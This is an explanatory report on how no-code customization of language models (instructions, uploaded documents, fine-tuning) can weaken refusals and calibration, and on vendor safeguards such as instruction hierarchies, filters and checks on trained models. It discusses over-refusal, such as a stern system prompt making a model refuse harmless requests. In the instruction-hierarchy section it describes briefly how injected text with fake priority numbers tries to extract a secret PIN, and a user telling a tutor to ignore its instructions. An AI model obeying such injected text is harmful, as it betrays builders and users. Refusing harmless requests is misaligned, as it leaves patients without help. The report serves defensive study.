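# Keeping AI models safe when non-experts customize them with no-code tools

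## What people change when they customize a model, and how safety is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a company sets by training the program on enormous amounts of writing. The companies that supply these models, called vendors, also train them to refuse requests that could lead to harm. Many organizations want an assistant narrower than the vendor's general product, such as one that knows their price list or writes in their house style. Making one used to take a programmer. With a no-code tool, a shop manager or a school secretary can make one in an afternoon by filling in forms, uploading files and writing instructions in ordinary language.

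The builder is the person who customizes the model, as distinct from the vendor who supplies it and the user who later talks to the result. The builder starts with an aligned model, which is the vendor's safety-trained model, and adds instructions, documents and sometimes extra training to make a customized assistant. These changes can unintentionally make the assistant answer harmful requests that the aligned model would have refused, or sound surer of its answers than their accuracy warrants, and neither fault produces an error message.

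A clinic receptionist might want an assistant to answer patients' questions, such as when the clinic opens, whether to eat before a blood test, or whether a child with a fever should come in today. She can customize a model by writing instructions, uploading documents or training it on examples.

### What each route changes

A model's answer depends on its input text and its weights, apart from some randomness in word choice. People can customize a model by adding instructions or documents to the input, or by training it, which changes the weights.

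Writing instructions is the easiest way to customize a model. The receptionist writes a paragraph saying that the assistant works for a family practice, keeps its answers short and friendly, and always gives patients a direct answer. According to *Creating and editing GPTs*, OpenAI's help page for its no-code assistants, instructions apply to every conversation and cover what the assistant should do, how it should respond and what it should avoid. The software places her paragraph and the vendor's own standing text at the start of each conversation, and together they make up the system instructions. The model's weights don't change, so she can get the aligned model back by deleting the paragraph. While the paragraph is in place, it can still affect safety, because an instruction to always give patients a direct answer, though sensible for a clinic, conflicts with refusing a request.

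Suppose she also uploads the clinic's handbook and its leaflets on blood tests. These are usually too long to include in every input, so the software uses retrieval. It cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a patient asks about fasting, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The weights again stay fixed, but the input now changes with each question, and the receptionist never sees most of the combinations. OpenAI allows 20 files of up to 512 MB each in one assistant, far more than she is likely to reread before launch. The company advises builders to put rules in the instructions and use files for reference material. However, the model receives both as text, and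 only its training keeps it from treating a stray sentence in an old handbook as an instruction.

Fine-tuning is further training on the builder's own examples. The receptionist collects, say, 400 past letters from patients with the clinic's replies. For each pair the training software computes how improbable the model finds the real reply:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

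Here x is the patient's letter, y₁, y₂ and so on are the fragments of the clinic's reply in order, and p is the probability the model gives each fragment given what came before. The software then shifts the weights slightly to lower L, and repeats this across all the examples, often several times. Afterwards the model writes like the clinic even without instructions. To undo the change, the builder has to go back to the original model, because deleting a paragraph of instructions no longer works.

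Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA, which takes less compute and memory, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training fewer numbers does not reduce the risk in proportion, because the model computes with the sum, and a small addition in the right place can change its behavior a great deal. Some services also offer reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the software shifts the weights toward the answers that scored well.

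L measures only how closely the model's replies match the clinic's. Patients seldom send a clinic harmful requests, so the 400 letters probably contain no refusals, and L has no term that preserves the refusals the model already had.

### What is on offer in December 2026

Several of the no-code tools available a year ago have been retired or soon will be. OpenAI's best-known no-code product is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with a builder's own instructions and files. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, personal accounts can no longer create custom GPTs, affected Enterprise customers could no longer create them from 26 October 2026, and the standard retirement date is 11 December. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives a later retirement date, 11 February 2027, for customers with an approved deferral and for those under FedRAMP, the US government's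 security program for cloud services.

Plugins are replacing custom GPTs. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a plugin as a bundle of skills and connections to outside services such as Slack. A builder makes one by describing it in a chat, and some builders can carry over the instructions and files of an old GPT. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* defines a skill as a reusable workflow that can include instructions, examples and code. Skills are open to eligible business, healthcare and education customers. The switch matters for safety because a custom GPT applies one builder's instructions to every conversation a user opens with it, while ChatGPT can bring in one or more skills whenever they look useful. An answer may then depend on text from several builders, none of whom has seen the combination.

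OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, which customers reach through its programming interface. OpenAI's timetable has these steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organizations that had never run fine-tuning could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not create new training jobs.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers cannot create new jobs either.

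Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Those built on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" variants shut down on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training job. The same list gave 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling multi-step assistants, and for Evals, OpenAI's platform for testing model output. OpenAI directs Evals customers to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool, and Agent Builder customers to a programming kit or ChatGPT's Workspace Agents.

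Google is also moving from fixed assistants to skills. *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks* (Tokuno, 2026) announced on 30 September that skills would replace Gems, the Gemini app's counterpart to custom GPTs. *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Gems on personal accounts became read-only on 17 November and disappear on 17 December. Google turns their instructions and supported files into draft skills. *Gemini Gems Are Now Skills* (AI Toolbox, 2026), a walkthrough by a company that sells a Gemini add-on, quotes Google notices that business accounts keep Gems until at least 1 March 2027 and schools until at least 1 June. The company's testers found the form for a new skill on a free account. The form takes a name, a description, instructions and up to 100 MB of files. Gemini, too, can pick a skill without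 the user asking for it.

Microsoft's main customization tool is Copilot Studio, a largely graphical program for building workplace assistants, which the company calls agents. Builders can write or upload a skill and add it to several agents. Microsoft also scheduled a preview for 30 June 2026 in which agents could draw on Teams messages and Exchange inboxes, according to a notice republished by the IT firm itelio. A clinic's inbox would give an assistant that answers patient questions plenty of material, but nobody would have edited it for that use.

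Microsoft has gone further than its rivals in offering fine-tuning without code. In its overview of Copilot Tuning, written for the early preview, Microsoft promised that business users could tune an agent "without coding or data science expertise". They could set its goals, add tools or train the model itself, by supervised fine-tuning on examples and by reinforcement learning. Microsoft's guide for administrators restricted the preview to organizations with at least 5,000 Copilot licenses, which excluded small clinics. Microsoft then paused tuning. According to a company notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, it would discard any training run unfinished by 20 August 2026 and bring tuning back inside Copilot Studio, in preview from September and for general use from December. Agents that already had a fine-tuned model would keep it. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) introduced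 a related service in June that applies reinforcement learning to a company's own data. It started as a private preview with support from Microsoft's engineers, and Copilot Studio was to get it later.

Fine-tuning for technical customers has a longer history. By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered it or had announced plans to, according to the Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Google and Amazon built it into the web consoles of their cloud platforms, where a customer picks a model, points to a file of examples and starts the job from a form. This requires no programming, but it does require a cloud account and a correctly formatted file, which few non-technical workers have.

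Vendors of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. A builder can fine-tune such a model on a rented machine, and free programs such as LLaMA-Factory let them choose the settings in a browser form. The vendor cannot prevent this by withdrawing a service, because the builder already has the model.

| No-code product | What the builder can change | Position in early December 2026 |
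|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT custom GPTs | Instructions, documents | Standard retirement on 11 December |
| ChatGPT plugins and skills | Instructions, examples, reference files | Open, depending on plan |
| Gemini Gems | Instructions, documents | Read-only on personal accounts |
| Gemini skills | Instructions, documents | Open to adults, including on free accounts |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Instructions, documents | Open to business customers |
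| Microsoft Copilot Tuning | Goals, tools, weights | Paused in August; general return planned from December |
| Browser forms for open-weight models | Instructions, weights | Open to anyone with a suitable machine |

For most non-experts, customizing a model at the end of 2026 means changing text. Much of the research on accidental damage concerns fine-tuning, so it applies most directly to the builders who can still fine-tune: those with open-weight models, those at large companies, and OpenAI's last fine-tuning customers.

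### Refusals, and how researchers count them

A model trained only on raw text will continue almost anything, including a request for help with a crime. Vendors change this with further rounds of training. In one, people write example conversations, some of which decline a harmful request, and the model is trained on them the same way the receptionist would train it on her letters. In another, the model produces several answers to one request, people (or a second model applying written rules) pick the best one, and training makes similar answers more likely. A refusal is an answer that declines the request, whether or not it explains why or offers other help.

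Vendors often also run separate filters around the model. But the model's refusals come from the same weights that store its knowledge of grammar and geography, and no separate part of those weights is reserved for safety. Later training on subjects unrelated to harm can therefore disrupt refusals, and Stanford HAI warned in 2024 that even harmless training data can weaken them.

Researchers measure how customization affects safety by giving a model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after the change. Suppose the aligned model answers 4 of 200 requests and the customized assistant answers 30 of the same 200. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, has risen from 2% to 15%. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same, including the randomness settings, because a model may refuse a request on one try and answer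 it on the next. With a small list, the measured rate can also differ from the true rate by chance. An assistant that answers none of 200 requests could still have a true rate as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Harmful compliance is easy to game on its own, because an assistant that refuses everything scores zero but is useless to a clinic. Careful studies therefore also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and they usually pick harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, the clinic's assistant should refuse to tell a patient how to alter a prescription to get more sedatives, but it should quickly help a patient who has taken a sedative twice by mistake and asks what to do. Refusing the second patient because the question mentions a sedative could cause harm.

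A single study can produce tens of thousands of answers, too many for people to read and sort into refusals and compliance. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is quick but crude, since a model may apologize and then comply, or decline in words that are not on the list. Many researchers therefore use a second language model, called an LLM judge. They give it the request, the answer and written criteria, and it labels the answer as a refusal or as compliance, or scores its harmfulness on a scale. The judge also makes mistakes, such as marking a vague and useless answer as harmful compliance or missing real harm in a politely worded one. It is good practice to have people label a sample and report how often the judge agrees with them. Comparing percentages across papers is risky because different judges can produce different rates for the same answers.

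### Calibration

An assistant can still refuse everything it refused before it was customized, yet mislead patients by sounding certain when it is wrong. Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 90 are right, it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level, even though 10 answers are wrong.

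A model's confidence varies across answers, and a single score has to combine the levels. Expected calibration error does this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

N is the total number of answers and nᵦ is the number in bin b. If the example included another 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55 were right, the gaps would be 20 points and 5 points. Because the bins are equal in size, the expected calibration error would be 12.5 points. The result depends somewhat on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries. A more serious weakness is that a model can score a perfect zero by reporting 70% confidence in every answer and being right 70% of the time, even though its confidence doesn't help a patient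 tell good answers from bad ones.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, partly addresses that weakness. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower is better. The 100 answers at 90% confidence give (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.25. Because of its overconfidence, the model in this example scores no better than one that put every answer at 50%. If it had reported 70% each time, it would have scored 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The remaining 0.21 comes from the model's failure to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which expected calibration error doesn't measure. Since the Brier score combines both faults in one number, studies often report it alongside expected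 calibration error.

Both measures require a number for the model's confidence. Researchers can use the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, ask it to state a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give different numbers for the same model. The clinic's patients see only the wording of the answer, and "you can safely skip the fasting" sounds equally certain whether the model's confidence is 95% or 55%.

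### Who should catch the damage

The receptionist will test her assistant by asking about opening hours and blood tests, get good answers and share the link. She has no reason to ask for anything harmful, so she will not find out that it no longer refuses some harmful requests. She also cannot tell a confident wrong medical answer from a confident right one. Someone else has to catch the damage, or the tool has to prevent it. People who work on the problem disagree about who should act and at what stage.

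Some would have the tool's designers limit what non-experts can change by leaving dangerous settings off the form. Others would leave the tool more open and have the vendor screen each user's training examples and examine the trained model before releasing it. A third group would test the completed assistant as a whole, including its instructions and documents, because that is what patients will use.

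Which safeguards work depends on which kinds of customization weaken a model's refusals. If only fine-tuning does, a tool without fine-tuning avoids most of the problem, and a vendor that offers it can check each model after training. If a paragraph of instructions or an old handbook can also weaken refusals, that check comes too early, because the builder adds the text afterward.

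## The case for limiting what the tool lets people change

The case for limiting no-code tools rests on the fact that builders cannot break a setting their tool does not have. Most safeguards depend on someone doing the right thing at the right moment. A warning works only if the builder reads it, and a test works only if someone thinks of the right questions. Leaving out an option protects builders equally well whether or not they have read the help pages, and it does so before any damage occurs.

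The case for limiting what people can change is strongest where ordinary software enforces the limit. If a form has no button for training, nothing a user types into it can start a training run. Other limits depend on how the model was trained. For example, vendors train models to put the vendor's instructions above the builder's, but models sometimes fail to do this. Most tools rely on both kinds of limit.

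### Keeping builders away from the weights

The bluntest limit is to offer no fine-tuning. The form for custom GPTs, which OpenAI is about to retire, has fields for a name, a description, conversation starters, instructions, files and a recommended model, plus switches for capabilities such as web search and running code. OpenAI lists no field that changes the model's weights or loosens a safety setting. Without fine-tuning, builders can't accidentally weaken the model's refusals by training it on harmless examples. They can also restore an earlier version if they make a mistake.

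It doesn't limit what a builder can do with text, or even fix which model processes that text. Users can switch from the recommended model to another, and ChatGPT may substitute a similar one if the recommended model is unavailable. The receptionist may therefore test her paragraph on one model while her patients get answers from a different one.

OpenAI is also withdrawing fine-tuning from its technical customers, but this is not evidence that it thinks fine-tuning is too dangerous for them. OpenAI published its timetable for the withdrawal without giving a reason. The introduction to the same page links the retirement of older models to the launch of "safer and more capable" ones, but that doesn't explain why customers can no longer train models. Low demand or high running costs would explain the decision just as well as safety concerns.

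### Ranking the vendor's rules above the builder's

If builders can write any instructions they like, the vendor needs a way to stop those instructions from overriding its safety rules. The usual solution is an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instruction sources that sets which one the model should follow when two conflict.

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has five levels of authority:

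- Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them, including OpenAI through its own standing text.
- System rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
- Developer instructions come from whoever builds on the model, including the maker of a custom GPT.
- User instructions come from the person in the conversation.
- Guidelines are weak defaults that context alone can override. A request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

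Some of the Spec's own rules have only developer-level or user-level authority, so they are defaults that a builder can explicitly replace. Uploaded files, quoted text and the output of outside tools have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. The model would therefore not follow a stray order in the clinic's old handbook. However, a builder's instructions can give a document authority, and "follow the handbook" might well do so.

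The model is supposed to collect the instructions that might apply to a request and give each one the rank of its source. It should then drop any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, that a later message at the same rank replaces, or that look like a mistake, and follow the rest.

OpenAI reorganized the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new edition as a way to help models exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He singles out one exception, the rule that a model should limit the side effects of its actions, which OpenAI moved down from root to user level. He also objects that OpenAI's description of the purpose of root rules now puts less emphasis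 on preventing physical harm and more on protecting personal information and obeying the law.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), most of the Spec's rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it keeps the set of unbreakable rules small to leave builders and users as much freedom as safety allows. So even a model that followed the ranking perfectly would let a builder change a great deal.

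### How a model learns the ranking

Only markers in the input identify which text came from the vendor, the builder or the user, so the vendor has to train the model to act on those markers.

One method is to train models on deliberate conflicts between user requests and system instructions. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite half of a set of user requests to conflict with the system instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model being trained for working out which instruction should take priority. When the two conflicted, the model had to reject only the conflicting part of the request and still help with the rest. The unchanged requests matter too, because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to distrust users in general.

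That experiment used two ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five: the platform's rules, the developer's instructions, each user's saved settings, the user's message, and data or tool output. Five ranks make ten pairs (5 × 4 / 2), and the model has to learn which side wins in each. The researchers built one dataset for supervised fine-tuning and another for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of answers to the same input. In its standard form, it lowers this quantity:

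L = −log σ( β × [ log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here x is the whole input, y⁺ is the answer that respects the ranking, and y⁻ is the one that violates it. The model in training gives an answer probability p, and a frozen copy from before this training gives it p₀. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training pushes. L falls as the model comes to favor y⁺ over y⁻ by a wider margin than the frozen copy did. A clinic's builder could never supply such pairs by accident, so this kind of training has to come from the vendor.

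The model also has to rank an instruction by its source and ignore any rank stated in its text. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which introduces a training dataset for the instruction hierarchy, includes text that imitates system instructions, with invented priority numbers, and demands a secret PIN. A model that follows those numbers will reveal the PIN.

This training doesn't always work. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give a user's request too much weight, so that an unsafe request overrides the system instruction that should have stopped it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn a fixed set of fewer than five ranks, and that it is unclear whether they can handle more. That limitation will matter more as skills replace single assistants. If ChatGPT loads two builders' skills at the same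 rank and the skills conflict, the ranking doesn't determine which one the model should follow, and OpenAI's tie-break favors the later message.

Constantin reports that OpenAI conceded in its October 2026 announcement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. OpenAI gives several reasons for this. Training can lag behind the latest edition or accidentally teach the wrong behavior. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. The Spec's ranking of instructions therefore makes a builder's careless sentence less likely to defeat a safety rule, but it cannot rule that out the way a tool can by not offering the option.

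### Safety text that builders cannot edit

A vendor can also put safety rules in a part of the system instructions that the form doesn't show. The receptionist then can't delete a safety rule while tidying up her instructions, and the vendor can correct the rule for every assistant at once. But the vendor's text reaches the model in the same way hers does. If the vendor tells the model to recommend a doctor for serious symptoms and she tells it to deal with everything in the chat, which instruction it follows again depends on its training.

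Adding more safety text can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that system prompts change how readily a model refuses more than how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A stern paragraph may therefore reduce harmful answers but also make the model refuse more patients. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives a mild example in which a higher-ranked instruction tells the model to avoid content about real public figures. Under the ranking, the model should then refuse to help a pupil with a homework essay on Taylor Swift, even though the refusal helps nobody.

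### Filters, sharing and outside connections

Some limits work regardless of how the model behaves. A moderation filter is a separate program that reads the user's message, the model's answer or both, and blocks text that scores too high for some type of harm. A tool can let builders adjust how strict the filter is, but not below a set minimum.

In 2025, Microsoft's products offered a range of filter settings with a minimum level. Azure's standard filters graded text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and by default blocked anything of medium severity or above. Customers could adjust the threshold, but they needed Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off. Copilot Studio gave builders a choice of moderation levels, with high as the default. A minimum level catches some harmful answers even when the builder's instructions have led the model to write them. It does not catch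 a polite but wrong answer about whether a feverish child needs a doctor, because such an answer contains none of the four kinds of content the filters grade.

Administrators of an organization's account can limit who builds assistants and who uses them. For custom GPTs in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, OpenAI lets them decide which roles may create or edit a GPT, and whether builders may share one by invitation only, across the workspace or more widely. They can also allow all outside GPTs, only those the workspace owner has approved, or none. A clinic could keep each new assistant invitation-only until a nurse had tried it. This reduces the number of people a bad assistant can reach but doesn't change the assistant itself.

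Connections to other services have a stricter default. A custom GPT can use an "action" to fetch data from an outside system or do something there, such as book an appointment. In a managed workspace, OpenAI blocks all actions until an owner lists the internet domains they may contact. If the clinic lists only its booking provider's domain, an action cannot send a patient's details to some other site, even if the builder or the model makes a mistake. However, allowing a domain also allows all its subdomains. A separate switch turns off apps, which are ready-made connections to outside tools, but it doesn't cover GPTs from outside the workspace.

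These controls are good for protecting privacy and limiting what an assistant can do, but they don't affect what it tells a patient. Somebody also has to choose the domains and the sharing level, so it's not entirely true that limits require nothing from the builder. A hospital has an IT department to make those choices, but in a small practice they may well fall to the receptionist.

### "Always answer, never send people elsewhere"

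Suppose patients complain that the clinic's assistant keeps telling them to phone the desk. The receptionist adds "Always answer, never send people elsewhere" to its instructions. She wants it to answer questions about parking and opening hours itself, but read literally, her instruction also forbids it from sending anyone to a doctor, a pharmacist or an emergency room.

Most of the controls cannot catch this. Her sentence changes no weights, contacts no outside domain and contains nothing for a moderation filter to block. The sharing setting only decides how many patients meet the result. That leaves the ranking, together with any safety text the vendor has added. Under the October 2025 Spec, the outcome depends on what the patient writes:

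| The patient's message | What the Spec asks of the model | Rank of that rule | Can her sentence override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets dizzy on standing up | Inform, and suggest a professional where appropriate | Developer | Yes |
| Feels low, with no sign of danger | Be supportive, and gently encourage further help | User | Yes |
| Hints at suicide | Urge immediate help if the danger is imminent | Root | No |
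| Has a child who is struggling to breathe | Try to prevent imminent harm | Root | No |

The ranking should therefore catch the two emergencies, but nothing in it would catch the other two cases. In the Spec's example of the dizzy patient, the good answer explains the likely cause and advises seeing a doctor if symptoms are severe or frequent. With the receptionist's line in place, the model could give the explanation, leave out that advice, and still follow OpenAI's rules as written.

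Many of a clinic's questions fall between these cases. For example, a parent might write that her ten-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and ask whether to come in today. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. If the model recognizes the danger, it will apply the root rule and send her to a doctor. If it treats the message as an ordinary medical question, the developer-level default applies, and the receptionist's sentence can replace that default. The baby's safety then depends on a classification that nobody at the clinic will see.

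The parent can't easily correct the mistake, because her messages rank below the builder's. The Spec illustrates this with a math tutor whose builder has forbidden it to give full solutions. If a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions, it should keep giving hints. That is sensible for homework, but the same ranking also makes it hard for a patient to override a builder's bad instruction that is harming them.

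The model's own judgment might help. OpenAI wants it to follow the intention behind an instruction as well as the wording, and a capable model might guess that "elsewhere" was never meant to include the emergency room. Mowshowitz welcomes the longer discussion of letter and spirit in the 2026 edition. The model's judgment may be what is most likely to help the dizzy patient, but it depends on how capable the model is, not on any limit in the tool.

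In the Spec, OpenAI commits that customization of ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override any rule above guideline level. This would protect the advice to see a doctor if it covered builders' instructions. But OpenAI only encourages administrators of organizations' accounts to follow the principle, and a clinic would normally have such an account. Mowshowitz found these top-level principles unchanged in the new edition.

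### What the limits cost

A vendor could close this gap by setting the advice to see a professional at system level, where no builder can change it. That would make some good assistants worse, such as one a hospital might build for its own doctors, who don't need a reminder to consult a doctor after each answer. Removing fine-tuning also has a drawback, because a model would learn the clinic's tone more thoroughly from its 400 letters than from a paragraph describing it.

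People who favor limits can reply that most builders want their own facts, tone and format, and can get them by pasting a few sample letters into the instructions. They can also reply that, for the hospital, the vendor could keep the strict setting as the default and lift it for customers who explain why they need it lifted, much as Microsoft did with Azure's filters. I find the second reply stronger because only the few organizations with an unusual need have to make the effort.

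In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI instead gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition may correct builders who are too strict, since users notice refusals. But it does little about builders who are too permissive, because an assistant that always answers seems more helpful than its rivals until an answer hurts someone.

Another objection is that strict limits drive builders away and move the danger to where nobody is monitoring it. Anyone who finds a vendor's tool too restrictive can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it through a browser form, which need not have an administrator, filters or vendor rules.

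Supporters of limits argue that the people who most need protection are the least likely to switch to a less restricted tool. A receptionist who wants to get home is unlikely to rent a machine to train a model. But one confident colleague can set up an open-weight tool for the whole office, and being able to use a browser form doesn't mean someone will notice that the model no longer refuses requests it used to refuse.

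Some arithmetic shows how much would have to go wrong. Let f be the share of builders who end up with a damaged assistant when the vendor offers everything, fine-tuning included. Let t be the share among those who can change only text, and o the share among those who leave for open tools. If a fraction m of builders leaves, the limit reduces the total damage when

(1 − m) × t + m × o < f

Suppose f is 10%, one builder in twenty leaves, and those who leave do four times as badly, so o is 40%. They then contribute 2 percentage points, and the limit still helps as long as t stays below about 8.4%. These figures are invented, but they show that the limit can still help when a small share of builders leave, even if those builders do badly.

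The result is much more sensitive to t. Removing fine-tuning helps a lot if t is close to zero, but hardly at all if t is close to f. The case for limits therefore depends on instructions and documents doing much less damage than fine-tuning. If a sentence like the receptionist's can weaken a model's refusals as much as a training run, the vendor has little left to remove, because a customization tool has to let people write instructions.

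## The case for vendor checks on training data and trained models

A vendor that leaves fine-tuning off the form also takes it away from builders who would have used it well. The alternative is to allow fine-tuning and have the vendor inspect each trained model before anyone uses it. When training runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor has the builder's file and the model from both before and after training. The receptionist has only the file, and she wouldn't know what to look for in it. The vendor also employs people who know how refusals fail and have already written safety tests for the original model. When they improve a test, it protects every customer who trains a model afterwards.

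The vendor can also refuse to release the model, which prevents the builder from deploying it. Unlike a ban on fine-tuning, a check blocks only the jobs that fail it. If the check is accurate, the clinic gets a model that writes in the clinic's tone and still refuses the requests it should.

Vendor checks work only where the vendor runs the training, so they don't help someone who trains an open-weight model on a rented machine. For everyone else, the case for these checks depends on how accurate they are.

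### From the uploaded file to the running model

Suppose the clinic belongs to a hospital group that uses Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and the receptionist uploads her 400 letters there. Before training starts, Microsoft automatically checks the file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, according to an edition of *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* written when GPT-4o and GPT-4 were the most advanced models a customer could train. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft doesn't charge for it. The receptionist gets a message with the categories found and the instruction to "fix the data and try again".

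If the file passes, training goes ahead. A vendor could also change the training itself so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests, but the checks described here cover only the training data and the trained model.

Microsoft then tests the new model before the customer can deploy it. It simulates conversations with the model, as it does with its base models, and looks for harmful answers in the same categories. If it finds too many, it blocks deployment, tells the customer which categories failed and waives the training charge. Microsoft logs only whether the model is deployable, which limits how much it keeps about the clinic but also means the clinic can't find out later whether its model passed easily or barely.

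According to its newer fine-tuning guide, Microsoft also runs the test when a customer pauses a job partway, and the unfinished model can be deployed only after the safety evaluations. Microsoft also offers automatic deployment, which puts a model into service once training finishes successfully. If a customer picks that option, Microsoft's test may be the only one anyone runs.

OpenAI tests trained models in more categories. *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide for its remaining fine-tuning customers, lists 13. Hateful content and hateful content that includes threats are separate categories, and others cover instructions for crimes, sensitive data and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail in any category. The customer can see which categories fell short. OpenAI suggests using the Model Spec to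 find ideas for extra training examples and tells customers to run their own tests too.

Neither company gives figures for its thresholds, and these figures matter a great deal for accidental damage. A 10% limit would block the assistant whose harmful compliance rose from 2% to 15%, but a 20% limit would allow its release, even though it had become more than seven times as likely to answer a harmful request. A vendor could avoid this by comparing each model with the one it started from and blocking any large rise in harmful compliance, but both companies describe a fixed limit. Customers can't change Microsoft's limits, even if they have set up their own content filters.

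Once the model is running, the vendor can still filter its inputs and outputs, as Azure does. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. OpenAI may also delay an answer while it runs further checks, or block a single user if the organization's software sends an identifier for each user.

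These runtime checks offer little protection against accidents. OpenAI currently aims its blocks at suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, and a clinic's patients are unlikely to trigger them. The supervised fine-tuning guide lists only GPT-4.1 models, which are older than GPT-5, so a fine-tuned model may not get these checks.

Before uploading a file, anyone who fine-tunes a model through Amazon or Google should ask whether the company tests the trained model as well as the data, and what happens if the model fails those tests.

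### What customers report

Customers' posts on OpenAI's forum describe a less orderly process. Each post is one person's account, and nobody else has examined the files. People whose jobs go through have little reason to post, so the complaints show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

Many of them concern files that OpenAI rejected without saying which lines were at fault. The thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* began with an academic who wanted GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. OpenAI rejected the file for having "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The examples contained some crude language, but the same task had run on GPT-3.5 without trouble. The thread had 43 replies by August 2025, according to OpenAI's forum index. One customer ran 900 examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool and removed the 17 it flagged, but OpenAI still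 rejected the rest. Another said that OpenAI had accepted for training some examples that the public tool flagged.

The academic quoted a reply from OpenAI's support team, which recommended reviewing the data, changing or removing any problematic examples, and checking the file in advance with the public moderation tool. Support later encouraged the academic to try again. The academic tried a public dataset of Twitter posts, and OpenAI rejected that too.

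Other customers describe the same mismatch. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the public tool flagged almost nothing in a customer's file, but OpenAI then refused it. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer could train GPT-3.5 on a file but not any of the GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 models. *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* reported in July 2025 that a customer had started two jobs at once on the same data. The files differed only in whether they labeled the standing instructions "system" or "developer". One job finished and OpenAI blocked the other.

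Azure customers have described similar trouble in two posts that received no answer. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) reported removing every conversation that OpenAI's tool flagged, but Microsoft rejected the file again for violence. The data included dialogue from films and television, and the error message didn't identify the faulty rows. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reported that the checks flagged 70 examples for violence, although a classifier needed to learn from them. Microsoft had already approved the organization to change its runtime filters, but that approval didn't cover the file screen.

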